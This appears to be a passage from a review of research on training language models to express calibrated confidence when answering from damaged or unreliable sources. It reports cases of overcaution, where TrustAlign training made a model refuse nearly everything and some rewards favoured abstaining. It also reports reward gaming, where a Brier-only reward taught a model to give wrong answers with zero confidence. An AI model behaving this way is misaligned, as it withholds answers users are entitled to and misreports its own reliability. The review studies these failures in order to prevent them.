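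RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of what might be wrong before it states its confidence. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses were less than half as long. Asking the conventionally trained model to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a developer can't get it just by changing the prompt.

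### Choosing the reward

Tan and colleagues compared many such rewards on three small models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
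| Correctness minus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

When the model was rewarded by Brier score alone, it learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence. Doubling the penalty did less harm, but the model still lost over half of its correct answers to hard questions and about a sixth of those to easy ones. This is expected because, under the doubled penalty, an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p² − p. That is negative when p is below one half, so giving up earns more. With the logarithmic penalty, giving up earns more whenever p is below about 65%, so a model trained with it would do better to give up than to offer "Barnes".

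A reward that is safe in theory can still fail in training. One reward that Tan and colleagues designed lowered accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easy problems in a difficult math set. RLCR's reward lowered it by about two points.

They also built rewards that are highest, on average, when q equals p, but that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. In most of their tests, the models' errors tended to be in the expected direction. A developer could use this where some mistakes do more harm than others, for example by penalizing overconfidence more heavily for drug doses than for the name of an engineer.

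### Teaching a model to use evidence

RLCR rewards a model for expressing honest doubt about an answer but doesn't teach it how to examine a page. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to teach this in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They labeled each document's credibility as high, medium or low, then gave GPT-3.5 the right answers and had it write explanations that took the labels into account. They then fine-tuned small models on about 15,000 examples.

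Credibility labels didn't reliably help without training. On questions where three-quarters of the news articles were fake, Llama 2 7B scored 18% without labels, 21% with them, and 44% after fine-tuning. Keeping the low-credibility documents with their labels also worked better than discarding them.

However, the labels came from outside the model. The researchers could label every fake article correctly because they had commissioned them. Each label was also the lowest of three scores, for relevance, age and source. A badly scanned page from a reliable archive would therefore either keep a high label despite its wrong digits or get a low one that also covered its correct details. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility from how well documents agree with one another, which avoids manual labels but could give high scores to documents that repeat the same mistake.

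*Double-Calibration* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a confidence score to each piece of evidence. The system answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. To find Snoopy's brother, it might look up "sibling of Snoopy", which returns Spike and Belle. One of the two is right, so the evidence scores 0.5. Adding "male" leaves only Spike and raises the score to 0.75, which is still below 1 because the formula discounts small samples. A small model learns to predict these scores for new questions and passes them to a larger model along with the evidence.

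With GPT-3.5 as the larger model, calibration error on one set of questions was 3–8%, compared with 11–20% for two earlier systems. The new system also retrieved a different form of evidence, so the confidence scores may not explain all of the improvement. A database entry is much tidier than a scanned page, but the same format would suit a damaged document, with one confidence score for the engineer's name and another for the year.

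Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, train a model to judge whether its evidence is sufficient. In half of their examples, software made sure that the key passage was present. In the other half it removed that passage and left distracting ones. The reward has three parts:

1. The model earns 0.5 for using the right format.
2. It earns another point for correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient. If it gets this wrong, scoring stops, even if its answer happens to be right.
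3. If the passages are sufficient, it earns more for quoting the key sentence and giving the right answer.

On questions about research papers, this raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B recognized missing evidence from 42% to 75%, but its accuracy when the evidence was present fell from 79% to 74%.

GRACE can work for damaged sources only if the software compares answers with the original text. If designers took the key sentence from a page that wrongly gives 1898, the model would earn points for quoting the error exactly.

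Of these methods, Liu and colleagues' is the closest to the present problem. They trained models on correct passages mixed with false or irrelevant ones. Each model wrote several responses to a question, judging every passage before it answered. Software kept the responses that judged the passages correctly and whose confidence best matched the outcome. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 of these lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average calibration error from 0.41 to 0.27. When the researchers trained only on answers and confidence figures, without the passage judgements, the error fell only to 0.35, and two other models got worse.

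One of their rules would work badly here. When passages contradict each other, the model is supposed to answer as if it had read none of them. When asked about an obscure bridge, the model would do better to work out which copy is damaged.

### A plan using paired documents

Developers could also train models on four-version documents like those proposed for testing, as long as they keep the training and test documents separate.

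1. The model sees one version of a document, without being told which, and a question about specific details.
2. It gives each detail with a confidence, for example "Barnes, 60%; 1893, 90%".
3. Software compares each detail with the original document and scores it using RLCR's reward.
4. The software averages the scores over a fixed list of details, so the model can't do better by leaving out a doubtful name or adding easy facts.
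5. In some runs, the model can search for a cleaner copy, at a small cost in points.

Training on the pages with only surface damage teaches the model not to doubt everything that reads badly. If 95% of the details on these pages are right, a model that assigns each detail a 60% chance of being right scores 0.12 points worse per detail than one that assigns 95%.

The model learns when to look further from the penalty for searching. Suppose a search subtracts 0.1 from the reward and finds a copy that makes the model 98% sure, which gives an expected reward of 0.96 before the penalty. For "Barnes", where the model is 60% sure, searching raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.86. For a year the model is already 95% sure of, searching would lower it from 0.90 to 0.86.

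Parts of this plan have been tried separately, all on small models or with an older one.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Rewarding calibrated confidence in a short answer | Tried (Damani and colleagues; Tan and colleagues) |
| Training on correct passages mixed with false ones | Tried with artificial errors (Liu and colleagues) |
| Training a model to recognize missing evidence | Tried (Zhao and colleagues) |
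| Separate confidence for each piece of evidence | Tried on knowledge graphs (Lu and colleagues) |
| Scoring each name, number and quotation on a damaged page against the original | Proposal |
| Using all four versions, including pages with only surface damage | Proposal |
| Charging for a search for a cleaner copy | Proposal |

### Blanket suspicion

A model trained on damaged pages may learn to distrust everything, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison includes a clear case of this. All four rows below use Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA. TrustAlign and ARENA are earlier training methods.

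| Training | Correct when the evidence was present | Recognized that evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% |

TrustAlign made the model refuse nearly everything. ARENA's reward made no allowance for missing evidence, and the model learned to answer regardless.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain how such a collapse can happen. They give a reward of 1 for success, a smaller reward c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. When c was 0.3 or more in a maze task, standard training led the model to choose the fallback every time. Once a model almost always abstains, it produces too few successes to learn from.

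Their method, GracefulRL, changes what training maximizes:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm makes rare successes count for much more. If c is 0.4 and a model abstains 99% of the time and succeeds 1% of the time, raising its success rate to 2% would add 0.006 to the ordinary average reward but 0.42 to the logarithmic one, so training would strongly push the model to start answering again.

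Arora and colleagues trained one model to follow instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a high-school math competition, the most cautious instruction cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

Another remedy is to reward abstention only when the model probably couldn't have answered correctly. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model try each question several times. If the model abstains twice, is right once and is wrong five times, each abstention earns a reward of 0.44. If it is instead right five times and wrong once, each abstention receives a penalty of 0.44.

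On real Google queries, the results imply that Llama 3 8B's wrong answers fell from 37% of all questions to 12%, while its right answers stayed at about 27%. A simpler reward of 1, 0 and −1 gave 34% right and 19% wrong. Compared with this simpler reward, the new method gave seven fewer wrong answers per hundred questions but also seven fewer right ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

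The proportion of damaged pages in training also matters. If half the training pages have a wrong year but only 5% of real pages do, a well-trained model will be far too suspicious of real pages. A page that would justify 70% confidence in its year under the training mix would justify about 98% in real use, where the odds of a correct year are 19 times higher. Developers should either match the real rates in training or correct for the difference.

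### Small languages and second-language writers

The training studies used mainly English text and offer little evidence on this risk. But in earlier experiments, Ki and colleagues found that models cite Swahili pages less accurately than English ones, and RLCR's reward could make this kind of bias worse.

Suppose every Swahili page in the training set is a poor machine translation with 30% of its years wrong. The model scores best by stating 70% confidence in the years on Swahili pages. It may then apply that figure to a report that a journalist wrote in Swahili, where 95% of the years are right. The model could likewise trust second-language speakers' English too little if clumsy grammar appears in training only on pages with wrong facts.

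The obvious remedy is to include sound pages by Swahili journalists and second-language writers in the training data. A model that states 70% for details that are right 95% of the time loses 0.06 points on each, so training would push it to distinguish these pages from bad translations. Developers should also measure calibration separately for original and translated pages in each language, because a model can be well calibrated on Swahili pages overall while trusting bad translations too much and good journalism too little. None of these studies tested either remedy.

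### Learning one generator's errors

In Liu and colleagues' training data, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the false and irrelevant passages but apparently not the correct ones. A model could therefore learn to distrust Gemini's style instead of checking the facts. The trained model did improve on passages from a real search system, which suggests that it learned more than to distrust Gemini's style. But those passages came from Wikipedia, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat a bad scan. Liu and colleagues also say that real retrieval errors may not fit their categories.

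To remove this shortcut, developers should run the correct pages through the same software as the false ones. If a translation program produces a page with a wrong year, the training set should also include pages from that program with the right year. As in testing, developers should use a mix of tools, but keep at least one scanner, one translator and one language model out of training for the final test. Zhao and colleagues similarly collected distracting passages with several search methods, so that some were harder to dismiss than others.

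### New kinds of damage

A model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on but 0.21 on other tests. If that 0.21 were all overconfidence, answers given 80% confidence would be right only 59% of the time. In some cases the model also assigned high confidence to two contradictory answers to the same question. A model trained on bad scans might be just as poorly calibrated on spun text.

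Other results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues' model, after training on trivia questions, gave more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA. Arora and colleagues' model did better, although its training covered only math. At its most cautious setting, it scored 0.68 out of 1 on a test of when to abstain in subjects such as history and medicine, compared with 0.59 for a standard version of a similar model.

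Fine-tuning on written examples before reinforcement learning can improve calibration but lower accuracy. When Damani and colleagues did this with math problems, calibration error on other subjects fell from 0.25 to 0.18, and accuracy fell from 51% to 44%.

Before release, developers can estimate how well the model will handle unfamiliar damage by leaving one kind, such as round-trip translation, out of training and testing the model on it. After release, they can check the assistant's confidence on details with known answers whenever it starts using a new archive or translation tool. If it assigns 80% confidence to 100 such details and gets only 60 right, they can lower its stated confidence for that source until they have retrained it.
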